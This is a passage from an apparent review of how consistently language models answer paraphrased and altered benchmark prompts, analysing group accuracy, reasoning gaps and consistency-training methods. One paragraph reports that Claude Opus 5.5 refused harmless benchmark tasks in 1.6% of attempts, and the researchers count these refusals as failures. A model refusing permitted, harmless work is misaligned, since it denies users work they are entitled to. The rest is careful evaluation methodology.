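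Other results are weaker evidence that particular prompts cause the failures. Among the top twelve models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any failed attempt had failures on only one prompt, but accurate models would show the same pattern by chance. If 10% of prompts had at least one failure and these prompts were scattered at random across groups, 85% of the affected groups would contain only one such prompt.

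The agreement between models is more informative. In groups that at least three models failed, the most-failed prompt accounted for 61% of the failed attempts on average, compared with an expected 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt. In one spatial reasoning group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant had 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three prompts had 11 failures between them. It had passed the audit, so it may simply be harder than the others. It is unknown whether people would also find it harder, because they attempted only the originals.

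### Reasoning effort, images, refusals and the grader

Most of the models can spend more or less effort on reasoning before they answer. More effort raised family pass^4 from 63.1% to 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and from 35.3% to 67.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but barely changed Gemini 4 Neon's score.

Raising GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning effort from low to the highest setting increased its family pass^4 from 74.3% to 92.4%. Its chance of answering a prompt correctly at least once in four attempts stayed at 97.9%, so the extra reasoning made it more consistent on prompts it could already solve. By the limits above, its group accuracy was between 80% and 91% at low effort and between 92% and 94% at the highest effort.

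Reasoning helped much less with images, which appear in 79 of the 136 groups. Lowering Carbon's reasoning effort cut its family pass^4 from 97.5% to 55.1% on maths and symbol tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. A judge model attributed 73% of all wrong answers to visual perception errors, most often misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. A second judge gave nearly the same share, although both judges were among the models being tested. The models were least accurate on the vision prompts, where people were most accurate.

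Some failures were refusals or attempts that reached the output limit. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its attempts. These refusals affected 4.4% of groups and lowered its family pass^4 from 67.4% to 63.0%. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached its output limit in 2.0% of attempts, spread over 14.7% of groups. Kelly and colleagues count both as failures, arguing that a model shouldn't refuse such harmless tasks. Counting them as correct would swap only three pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking.

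Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers. In an audit, Claude Fable 5.2 examined one failed response for each of the 1,492 combinations of model and prompt with a wrong answer. The cases it flagged as possibly correct represent about 3% of wrong answers, or 0.3% of all attempts. If a group needs sixteen right answers and each grading error fell in a different group, that 0.3% could cause almost 5% of groups to be wrongly marked as failed. The effect on the best models should be smaller, because they gave few wrong answers. GPT-6.2 Astra had about 73, so 3% would be two responses. The audit covered only failures, so it couldn't detect wrong answers that the grader had accepted.

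### Is this evidence about rephrasing?

In one group from the benchmark, the original question shows a sentence in coloured letters and asks for the colour of the second letter of every word. The variants ask about the third letter of each word in a neon sign, every vowel in a phrase, and the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard. These are altered variants, each with its own image and answer. A model that fails the neon sign variant may have understood the question but misread the image.

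This probably explains much of the difference between the correlations here and those for paraphrases. The paraphrase correlations were about 0.5 for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, and about 0.6 for both ChatGPT on BRAINTEASER and the model that Johnson and Marasović tested on CondaQA. The BRAINTEASER and CondaQA studies also included altered variants, which correlated less strongly with the original than paraphrases did.

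How the researchers selected prompts could also have weakened the correlations. Suppose a model never fails a prompt in half of the groups and answers each prompt in the other half correctly 80% of the time. The correlation within groups is then 0.11. If the researchers discard the first half because no model failed those prompts, the remaining groups are all equally hard and the correlation drops to zero. Kelly and colleagues removed prompts that no model on their panel failed, as well as groups whose original prompts people found hard, which narrowed the range of difficulty at both ends.

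They reply to concerns about selection that 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting prompts, and that models do about equally well on originals and variants. The first point makes it less likely that the prompts disadvantage particular models. The second is weaker, because originals and variants were both included only if a model had failed on them. But the filter was loose, since one miss in four attempts by the weakest model on the panel was enough, and GPT-6.2 Astra still passes most groups without an error. Selection alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

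Random variation between attempts also weakens a correlation. GPT-4.1's results on GSM8K should contain less of this variation because sampling was turned off. If attempts at the same prompt correlate at two thirds or more, removing the variation would raise a correlation of 0.20 to at most 0.30, still well below the figures for paraphrases.

The models in *Humanity's First Exam* are also newer and more accurate than those in the paraphrase studies, and their few remaining errors may be less tied to whole tasks. A direct test would give the same 18 models several attempts at checked paraphrases of the 136 originals, with the images and answers unchanged. A correlation near 0.5 would suggest that the altered content is the cause. If it stayed below 0.2, many of these models' remaining errors would depend on the wording.

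## Groups whose variants change more than the wording

Many benchmarks besides *Humanity's First Exam* score groups of variants that differ in more than wording. A model may fail such a variant because of a larger number, a more complicated figure or an extra fact, even if it understands the wording.

A model can overlook the rewording in a paraphrase without harm, because the answer stays the same. But when an edit changes the answer, a model that overlooks it will get the variant wrong. The model then fails the group because it reacted too little to the change in wording, rather than too much.

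### Small edits that change the answer

For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, researchers edited items from ten existing tests, usually in ways that changed the right answer. They didn't look at any model's answers while editing, so they did not select edits that a particular model failed. In one of the tests, NLVR2, the task is to judge whether a statement about two photographs is true. One original statement, that two chow dogs with similar colours and poses are face to face in one image, is true. Each edit makes it false, by changing the dogs to cats, changing two to three, making the colours different, or replacing one of the photographs.

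The model LXMERT scored 76.4% on the original NLVR2 test and 61.1% on the edited items, but it got the original and every edit right in only 30.1% of the groups. Each original had about two edits, so if the model's errors were independent, it would have gotten every item right in roughly 28% of the groups. Most of the drop from 76% to 30% therefore comes from requiring about three correct answers per group.

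In a test on film reviews, each group has one review and an edited version with the opposite sentiment. BERT classified 93.8% of the original reviews and 84.2% of the edited ones correctly, and got both right in 77.8% of the groups. That is about the lowest share possible given those two accuracies, so BERT almost never got both versions wrong. A model that overlooks the edit and gives both versions the same label produces this pattern, because exactly one of the labels is right.

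The grammar parser that scored 17.3% in an earlier section has the same problem. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The researchers conclude that the parser tends to attach the phrase to one of the two words and almost never switches when the rest of the phrase changes. Choosing at random for each sentence would have passed 25% of the groups.

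To check whether the edited items were simply harder, researchers who hadn't written them answered at least 100 originals and their edited versions from each of four tests.

| Test | People: original | People: edited | Model: original | Model: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (sentiment of film reviews) | 94.3% | 93.9% | 93.8% | 84.2% |
| Perspectrum (for or against a claim) | 91.5% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 85.7% |
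| Quoref (who or what a passage refers to) | 95.2% | 88.4% | 70.5% | 55.4% |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new case) | 76.0% | 73.0% | 47.7% | 32.5% |

People lost much less than the models did, so extra difficulty can't explain most of the models' losses on these tests. Quoref is the least clear case, since people lost nearly half as much as the model. The researchers measured human accuracy on single items and didn't report how often people got a whole group right.

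The check also left out DROP, a reading test on which the model's score fell furthest, from 79.9% to 54.2%. Some of the DROP edits add reasoning steps, which should make a question harder, but these weren't the model's main difficulty. It scored 67.5% on those edits and only 47.3% on edits that changed the order of events.

### Mathematics with new numbers

Three mathematics benchmarks from earlier sections use programs to generate new versions of each problem. Srivastava and colleagues' functional version of MATH adds three new versions of each original problem. *UGMathBench* takes its 5,062 problems from a university's online homework system, which gives students different numbers to prevent copying. *DynaMath*'s questions are about images. Most of its 501 programs redraw the image, for example by moving a curve or changing the connections in a network, but 31 keep the image and change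 only the text.

The table shows the best model in each study. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

| Benchmark | Best model | Prompts per group | Accuracy | All correct | All correct if failures were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional MATH | GPT-4 | 4 | 26.0% (originals only) | 10.8% | not available |
| UGMathBench | o1-mini | 3 | 68.0% (average) | 56.3% | 31.4% |
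| DynaMath | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 64.8% (average) | 35.3% | 1.3% |

GPT-4 solved 1,299 of the 5,000 original MATH problems and got every version right for 541. For 239 of those 541, the researchers had found no way to vary the problem, so the new versions were identical to the original. Without those 239, GPT-4 solved 1,060 problems in their original form and every version of 302 of them, or 28%.

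On the other two benchmarks, the best model scored far above the independence baseline. The beta-binomial model gives a correlation between versions of about 0.65 for o1-mini and very roughly 0.55 for Claude, similar to the paraphrase correlations in earlier sections. Failures can therefore still be concentrated in the same groups when the content changes, probably partly because the tasks vary widely in difficulty. On UGMathBench, for example, the 23 models averaged 62.8% all-correct in arithmetic but less than 10% in abstract algebra and in differential equations.

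### Does the gap measure missing reasoning?

Srivastava and colleagues call the drop in accuracy when a model must solve every version of a problem the "reasoning gap". They argue that a model that solves a problem by reasoning should also solve its new versions, so they take a gap of 0 to mean "true reasoning" and a gap of 100 to mean full memorisation. *UGMathBench* also treats a gap of 0 as true reasoning.

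The two papers report their gaps in different units. Srivastava and colleagues divide the drop in accuracy by accuracy on the originals, which gives GPT-4 a gap of 58% and the weakest model they tested a gap of 80%. *UGMathBench* subtracts all-correct accuracy from average accuracy, which gives o1-mini a gap of 11.7 points. Dividing that by o1-mini's average accuracy would give 17%. Even in the same units, the gaps wouldn't be comparable, because the groups differ in size.

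A model can have a small gap without reasoning. Under the UGMathBench formula, a model that gets everything wrong has a gap of zero, and the least accurate model in that study, DeepSeek-MoE 16B, has the smallest gap, at 3.85 points, with an average accuracy of 5.8%. Dividing the gap by accuracy removes this problem, but a model that had memorised every version would still have a gap of zero.

A large gap doesn't require missing reasoning either. Suppose a model always chooses the right method but makes an arithmetic slip on 5% of prompts at random. Its average accuracy is 95%. If each problem has three versions, it gets all of them right for 86% of problems, a gap of 9 points. If each has ten, it gets all of them right for 60%, a gap of 35 points, which is larger than Claude's on DynaMath.

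UGMathBench examined 100 problems on which o1-mini had failed at least one version and found that calculation errors were the most common kind. o1-mini had failed all three versions of 56 of these problems, which lowers average accuracy and all-correct accuracy equally. The gap between the two comes entirely from the other 44, on which it got at least one version right.

Students make slips too. In a sample of 100 problems from the same homework system, they answered correctly 56.5% of the time on their first attempt and 96.1% on their last. Some must have learned the method in between, but others probably knew it from the start and corrected a mistake.

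**Harder numbers.** Textbook authors usually choose numbers that keep the calculation short, but a program that draws them at random may not. *DynaMath* gives this as a likely reason for Claude's calculation errors, which made up 18.9% of its failures in the paper's analysis.

An example from Srivastava and colleagues shows how much a new version can differ from the original. The original problem has two spinners, one labelled 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the other 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and asks for the probability that their product is a two-digit even number. The program can produce versions that ask about a product of up to ten digits, with five-digit numbers on the spinners. It can also add numbers to the first spinner while the text still says it has four sections. GPT-4 replied "NO SOLUTION" to all three new versions. The researchers took this as a sign that its right answer to the original was spurious,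 but the new versions were probably much harder, and some may have been self-contradictory.

Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their programs occasionally produced unreasonably large numbers. They also list correct answers that their grader rejected, such as an unevaluated C(21,7). They didn't ask the models to reason step by step, and they expect that doing so would have narrowed the gap.

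Random slips can't explain most of GPT-4's gap on MATH, because they would have kept widening it with each added version. The gap was close to its final value with one new version and hardly changed between two and three. Causes that affect every new version of a problem, such as large numbers or a strict grader, could still produce this pattern.

*DynaMath* asked four models the same questions five times, with random sampling turned down as far as possible. Between 92.5% and 99.0% of the answers matched the first one. At the lower figure, chance could affect many groups of ten. If the mismatches were spread evenly, they could affect more than 40% of groups for GPT-4o, whose answers matched 94.1% of the time. For Qwen2-VL 72B, whose answers matched 98.9% of the time, they could affect only about a tenth of groups, too few to explain a gap of 27 points.

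A count of repeated failures is better evidence. For 18% to 30% of the questions, depending on the model, it could solve some versions but gave the same wrong answer to another version every time. One question shows the graph of an absolute-value function and asks whether the function is differentiable at x = 0. GPT-4o answered correctly when the sharp corner was at 0, but when the corner was elsewhere, its answer usually still placed the corner at 0.

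In that example, the model seems to have recalled the familiar version of the problem. Claude similarly repeated the standard answer of 2π for the period of a wave, even though the period varied between versions. But the researchers attributed only 4.1% of Claude's failures to repeating an answer when the conditions had changed. They attributed 33.1% to misread figures and 26.6% to faulty reasoning.

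*UGMathBench* tested memorisation by training Llama 3 8B on part of one version of the benchmark. When the share of the test included in the training data rose from 5% to 20%, the gap grew only from 3.43 to 4.64 points. It would have grown by 5 points if the model had previously failed all the extra problems and then learned to answer only those problems, and only in that version. Either the model memorised few of them, or the training also helped with the other versions. Either way, the gap was a poor way to detect test questions in the training data.

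A gap therefore shows that a model's results vary between versions of a problem, but not why. Giving the model a calculator would show how much of the gap comes from arithmetic. Choosing new numbers that are about as hard to calculate with as the old ones would show whether the model depends on the original numbers themselves.

### Which changes do the most damage?

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a competition to predict which correct answers to olympiad problems will survive a change to the problem, using seven kinds of change. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to that competition and examines which changes matter most. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues had a language model rewrite problems using four of these kinds of change, and a rewrite passed if three other models all reached the original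 answer.

| Change | What it tests | Rewrites that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Reading the same problem in other words | 88% |
| Typos | Tolerating errors in spelling or formatting | not checked |
| Renaming | Working with other names for variables or objects | 77% |
| Distractor | Ignoring a plausible but irrelevant fact | 82% |
| New domain | Recognising the same mathematics in another setting | 74% |
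| Expert rewrite | Applying conventions and unstated assumptions | not checked |
| No solution | Noticing that the premises conflict or that one is missing | not checked |

Only the last of these changes the right answer. Even so, a model that fails a variant with a distractor may have understood every sentence but misjudged which facts mattered.

Not all the rewrites that failed the check were faulty, because some failed only when one of the checking models didn't settle on an answer. But if defects follow the same order as the failures, changing the domain will produce more of them than rephrasing, and comparing raw scores will make changing the domain look more damaging than it is.

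Štefánik and colleagues list some large drops in accuracy on single problems. GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to 60% on one problem after a rephrasing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 60% to 30% on another after typos were added. They chose these cases to show that such changes can disrupt strong models, so the figures aren't averages. Every figure in the list is a multiple of ten, which suggests ten attempts per version. If so, a drop from six right answers to three could easily be chance.

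Ishraq and colleagues looked for a more general pattern. The competition's organisers label a model's correct answer spurious if any one kind of change lowers its accuracy by at least 25 points. In a sample of olympiad problems tested on eight systems, the no-solution change was decisive in 43% of cases, and surface changes in 10% or fewer. Only seven problems suited this comparison, so the exact percentages mean little, but the difference is large.

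The order was different on the easier MATH benchmark. Moving a problem to a new domain lowered the accuracy of a small version of DeepSeek-R1 by at least 25 points on 86% of the problems it had solved. This probably counts only problems that received such a rewrite, since 39 of the 137 labelled ones didn't. Faulty rewrites may account for part of the 86%.

Other benchmarks also suggest that changes to a problem's content reduce accuracy more than surface changes do. In *DynaMath*, the two models analysed by type of change were most sensitive to changes in the structure of a network, the geometry of a figure or the type of function. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) made two new versions of each of 279 of the hardest MATH problems, one with a simple change and one altered so that the original solution no longer works. On the second kind, o1-mini's accuracy fell by 16.49%. The researchers warn that models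 apply learned methods without checking that they still fit. A model with this serious weakness could still answer every paraphrase correctly.

The same is true of overlooking a contradiction. Ishraq and colleagues gave two small models competition problems with an added premise that made them impossible. Skywork-OR1-Math 7B never pointed out the contradiction in 274 responses, and in 44% it gave the answer to the original problem. Qwen3.5 4B reached its length limit without declining to answer in 79% of responses. In a separate test with a higher limit, Qwen identified the contradiction in 23% of responses to the problems most familiar to it and 39% to the least familiar. Differences in problem length may explain part of this gap.

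Where two of the four small models had labels for the same problem, the labels matched in all 20 pairs. Whether an answer survived therefore depended more on the problem and its rewrites than on the model. If a group mixes all seven kinds of change, its score may largely depend on whether it includes an impossible version. To measure sensitivity to wording, researchers should score the paraphrases as a separate group.

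## Attempts to raise the score by prompting and training

A model can raise its group accuracy without answering any more prompts correctly. Model B from the first section got one task right in all four wordings and each of the other four tasks right in three. Suppose it lost its three right answers on one of those four tasks but gained the missing answer on each of the other three. It would still have 16 right answers out of 20, but its group accuracy would rise from 20% to 80%, the same as Model A's.

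A group score can rise because a model gives more right answers or because its errors fall on fewer tasks. Researchers have tried to raise consistency by giving models more time to reason, training them on rewordings, rewarding answers that agree, and having models rephrase a question before answering it.

### Cycle-consistent training

An early result, from 2019, concerns questions about images, so it is weak evidence about current language models. Shah and colleagues developed a method they call cycle-consistent training, which repeats these steps:

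1. The model answers a question about an image.
2. A second component receives that answer, as a set of probabilities, along with the image features the model focused on. It writes a question to fit them, and learns to do this by trying to reproduce the original question. Random noise varies the wording.
3. The model answers the generated question.
4. Training adjusts the model towards the correct answer to the original question in both cases.

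Some generated questions are faulty, so a filter keeps only those that the model answers correctly or that closely resemble the original. On a standard test, the accuracy of a model called BAN fell from 66.0% to 65.0% without the filter and rose to 66.8% with it. Steps 3 and 4 also began only after both components could produce reasonable output, because otherwise the components might have learned to work together using nonsensical output.

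The table shows the results on VQA-Rephrasings, the collection of human rewordings, which the researchers used only for testing.

| Model | All four right: before | All four right: after | Accuracy on rephrasings: before | Accuracy on rephrasings: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 34.5% | 42.6% | 51.2% | 52.6% |
| Pythia | 39.5% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
| BAN | 39.9% | 48.2% | 55.9% | 56.6% |

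BAN's accuracy on the rephrasings rose by only 0.7 points, which would normally add about one point to group accuracy. Most of the 8.3-point gain in group accuracy would therefore have to come from errors being concentrated in fewer questions.

The exact size of that gain is uncertain because some of the published consensus scores are inconsistent with each other. In groups of four, the share with exactly three right answers is 4 × (CS(3) − CS(4)). Given MUTAN's published CS(3) and CS(4), its CS(2) must therefore be at least 45.1%, but the published figure is 43.6%. *Contrast and Classify* (Kant, Moudgil and colleagues, 2020) lists BAN's CS(3) as 47.5% before the training and 51.8% after it, a gain of 4.3 points, which is about half the gain in CS(4).

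Kant and colleagues also found that a newer model with no paraphrase training got all four wordings right in 51.8% of groups, more than BAN did after cycle-consistent training. Adding machine-made paraphrases to its training data raised the score only to 52.4%. They then added a training objective that makes the model's internal representations of a question and its paraphrases more alike, while separating those of questions with different answers. This raised it to 54.0%.

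The four consensus scores are consistent with each other, so we can work out how many groups had each number of right answers. The new objective reduced the share of groups with mixed results from 27.5% to 26.3% and the share with no right answers from 20.2% to 19.7%. If the correlation between wordings had stayed the same, the one-point rise in per-prompt accuracy would explain about three quarters of the 1.6-point gain in group accuracy. The new objective therefore made the model somewhat more accurate but hardly changed how its errors were distributed.

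### Fine-tuning on difficult paraphrases

*Hallucination-R1* reports a much larger redistribution of errors in a language model. The researchers used their paraphrase writer, trained to produce rewordings that cause failures, to reword training questions from SimpleQuestions. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to give the reference answer to each valid rewording. They tested it on new questions from SimpleQuestions and PopQA, another set of factual questions, with up to eight paraphrases per question from each of four writers.

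| Test questions | Paraphrase writer | Per-prompt accuracy | Group accuracy | Any-variant accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | Trained writer | 21.2% → 26.4% | 6.1% → 16.9% | 38.3% → 35.4% |
| SimpleQuestions | DeepSeek-V3 | 21.6% → 26.3% | 5.7% → 18.3% | 42.0% → 36.0% |
| SimpleQuestions | Qwen2.5-32B | 22.2% → 26.7% | 6.3% → 18.7% | 41.2% → 35.9% |
| SimpleQuestions | Qwen3-8B | 24.5% → 27.4% | 10.8% → 19.1% | 40.8% → 35.9% |
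| PopQA | Trained writer | 14.3% → 17.0% | 3.8% → 8.1% | 24.3% → 23.0% |
| PopQA | DeepSeek-V3 | 15.9% → 17.9% | 6.1% → 10.6% | 26.5% → 24.5% |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-32B | 16.7% → 18.1% | 7.9% → 11.1% | 26.2% → 24.1% |
| PopQA | Qwen3-8B | 17.1% → 18.7% | 9.2% → 12.9% | 24.5% → 23.0% |

With DeepSeek-V3's paraphrases of SimpleQuestions, group accuracy more than tripled while per-prompt accuracy rose by less than five points. Under the beta-binomial model, the rise in per-prompt accuracy alone would have raised group accuracy to only about 8%. The rest of the gain came from more uniform results within groups, as the correlation between paraphrases rose from roughly 0.55 to 0.8.

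Any-variant accuracy fell in every row. The researchers conclude that the model mostly became more consistent on questions it could already answer, rather than learning many new facts. But it may also have become more consistent in its guesses. In the earlier example of a model that assigns equal probability to three possible prizewinners, any-variant accuracy is about 96% but group accuracy is close to zero. If training makes the model name the same one of the three every time, both measures become 33%, the same as its per-prompt accuracy, even though the model has gained no information about who won.

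The study has no comparison model fine-tuned on the original questions alone, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the paraphrases. Training on short factual questions might also have made the answers more uniform. The researchers call the experiment preliminary.

### RoParQ: restating the question before answering

Choi fine-tuned models to restate a question before answering it, using the RoParQ benchmark. RoParQ's multiple-choice questions come from MMLU, ARC, CommonsenseQA and MathQA. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each paraphrased every question, and Llama 3.1 8B then answered all three wordings with the options in eight orders. A wording passed if Llama answered it correctly in all eight orders. Choi kept only the questions on which one or two of the three wordings passed, 10,274 of 31,610.

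The fine-tuning prompt told the model to restate the question, write a paraphrase, and use it to check that the same option was still correct. Choi trained three small models this way and tested them on 470 general-knowledge questions and 1,071 maths questions. A higher XParaCon means less variation in accuracy between wordings.

| Model | General knowledge: accuracy | General knowledge: XParaCon | Maths: accuracy | Maths: XParaCon |
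|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 2.19 | 73.8% | 1.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 79.8% | 2.63 | 68.5% | 2.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.9% | 3.22 | 86.3% | 3.11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.2% | 3.27 | 93.4% | 3.76 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7% | 2.66 | 34.4% | 2.73 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 73.5% | 2.85 | 40.5% | 2.62 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85.5% | 3.12 | 89.9% | 3.44 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2% | 2.85 | 94.2% | 4.49 |
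| Qwen3 4B, fine-tuned | 82.1% | 2.92 | 95.1% | 4.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 86.6% | 3.14 | 93.5% | 4.03 |

XParaCon rose in five of the six comparisons. For Llama on general knowledge, the average standard deviation between wordings fell from about 22 points to 16. However, Llama's accuracy on maths fell by 5.3 points. Choi sees this as a possible trade-off between consistency and correctness.

Choi concludes that the fine-tuned small models are about as consistent as much larger ones, but the table gives limited support for this. On general knowledge, all three still score below the larger models in their families. On maths, only Qwen3 4B scores above its larger relative, and it already did before fine-tuning.

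The fine-tuned models also received an instruction to paraphrase during the test, while the original models received a plain question. Some of the gain could therefore come from the instruction rather than the training.

The way Choi selected the questions also favours the fine-tuned Llama. The original Llama had made at least one mistake in every group that Choi kept, so almost any change to the model would make it pass some of these groups, even if it were no more robust in general. This matters less for Mistral and Qwen, because Choi didn't use their answers to select the questions.

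Choi doesn't report group accuracy, and it can't be calculated from the published averages. The fine-tuned Llama's accuracy and XParaCon scores on general knowledge are consistent with a group accuracy anywhere from zero to about 70%.

### Self-paraphrasing without training

Faghih and colleagues tested a similar instruction without fine-tuning. They asked seven models to write several paraphrases of a SimpleQA question and then answer it using those paraphrases. They also told the models to admit when they didn't know the answer.

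| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 56.7% → 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% | 95.3% → 87.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 97.2% → 77.1% |
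| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% |

Six of the seven models gave more correct answers, which the researchers take as a sign that self-paraphrasing helps models retrieve knowledge. But most of those six also attempted many more questions, and a model could get a similar result by guessing more often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose by 3.1 points and its wrong answers by 28.7, so only about one in ten of its additional answers was right.

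GPT-4.1's results are the best evidence for the method, because its correct answers rose by 2.4 points while its wrong answers barely changed. GPT-4o became more cautious, giving fewer correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

These are ordinary accuracy figures, so they don't show whether group accuracy improved. To test that, researchers would have to give the same instruction with every wording of each question and count the groups in which all the answers were right. A model might answer more consistently if it turned every wording into similar paraphrases, but it might also write different paraphrases each time, which would add a new source of variation.

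### Rewarding answers that agree

Reinforcement learning can reward consistency directly. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) applies it to systems that look up documents before answering. The method, Con-RAG, has a model answer each of six paraphrases of a question four times. An answer earns a higher reward the more words it shares with a sample of the answers to the other paraphrases. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. Where a reference answer exists, the researchers can also reward accuracy.

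Qwen2.5 3B was trained on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with each of the two rewards alone and with both together. A judge model measured agreement between the answers to five paraphrases.

| Reward | Exact match with reference | Reference appears anywhere in answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.0% | 58.0% | 73.0% |
| Agreement only | 51.5% | 59.0% | 79.0% |
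| Accuracy only | 54.0% | 60.4% | 75.0% |
| Both | 60.0% | 68.0% | 81.8% |

Rewarding agreement alone raised exact matches by 9.5 points, although the model never saw the correct answers. The researchers suggest that correct answers recur across paraphrases more often than invented ones, so rewarding agreement tends to reward correctness. But the more lenient accuracy measure rose by only one point, so much of the gain in exact matches may come from changes in how the model phrased its answers. Combining the two rewards raised even the lenient measure by ten points.

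A model that gives the same wrong answer to every paraphrase earns the full agreement reward. The paper acknowledges this and argues that consistent errors are better than inconsistent ones, though that depends on how the model is used, as it did with Models A and B. On Natural Questions, where the researchers rewarded only agreement and asked for longer answers, Llama 3.1 8B's agreement rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, while its judged accuracy fell from 61% to 59%.

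*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) combines rewards for correctness and consistency across different orders of the answer options, rather than different wordings. When the model acts as a judge, for example, it gains a point if it makes the same choice in both orders and loses one if it doesn't.

Neither method rewards a model for getting an entire group right. Such a reward would match group accuracy exactly, but a weak model would rarely receive it. Before fine-tuning, for example, Qwen3-8B passed only about 6% of the groups with DeepSeek-V3's paraphrases of SimpleQuestions.

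### Do the gains carry over to new rewordings?

The image studies provide some evidence that they do, because the models were trained on machine-generated questions and improved on rewordings written by people. The two sets still had much in common, since both consisted of short questions about similar images.

*Hallucination-R1* tests this more directly. After Qwen3-8B was trained on paraphrases written by one language model, its group accuracy on SimpleQuestions rose by 11 points on that model's paraphrases and by 8 to 13 points on those of three other models. The improvement was therefore not limited to one model's way of rewording questions. On PopQA the gains were only 3 to 5 points, so the improvement carried over better to new paraphrasers than to a new set of questions. Both tests used short factual questions reworded by language models, so the result may not extend to dialect, typing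 errors or long problems.

Con-RAG's gains also partly carried over to new questions. Training on Natural Questions raised Llama's agreement on ELI5, a set of questions that call for longer explanations, from 62.8% to 69.5%, compared with 72.7% after training on ELI5 itself. But the same model wrote the paraphrases for both sets, so this doesn't test a new kind of rewording. RoParQ also used the same two models to paraphrase its training and test questions.
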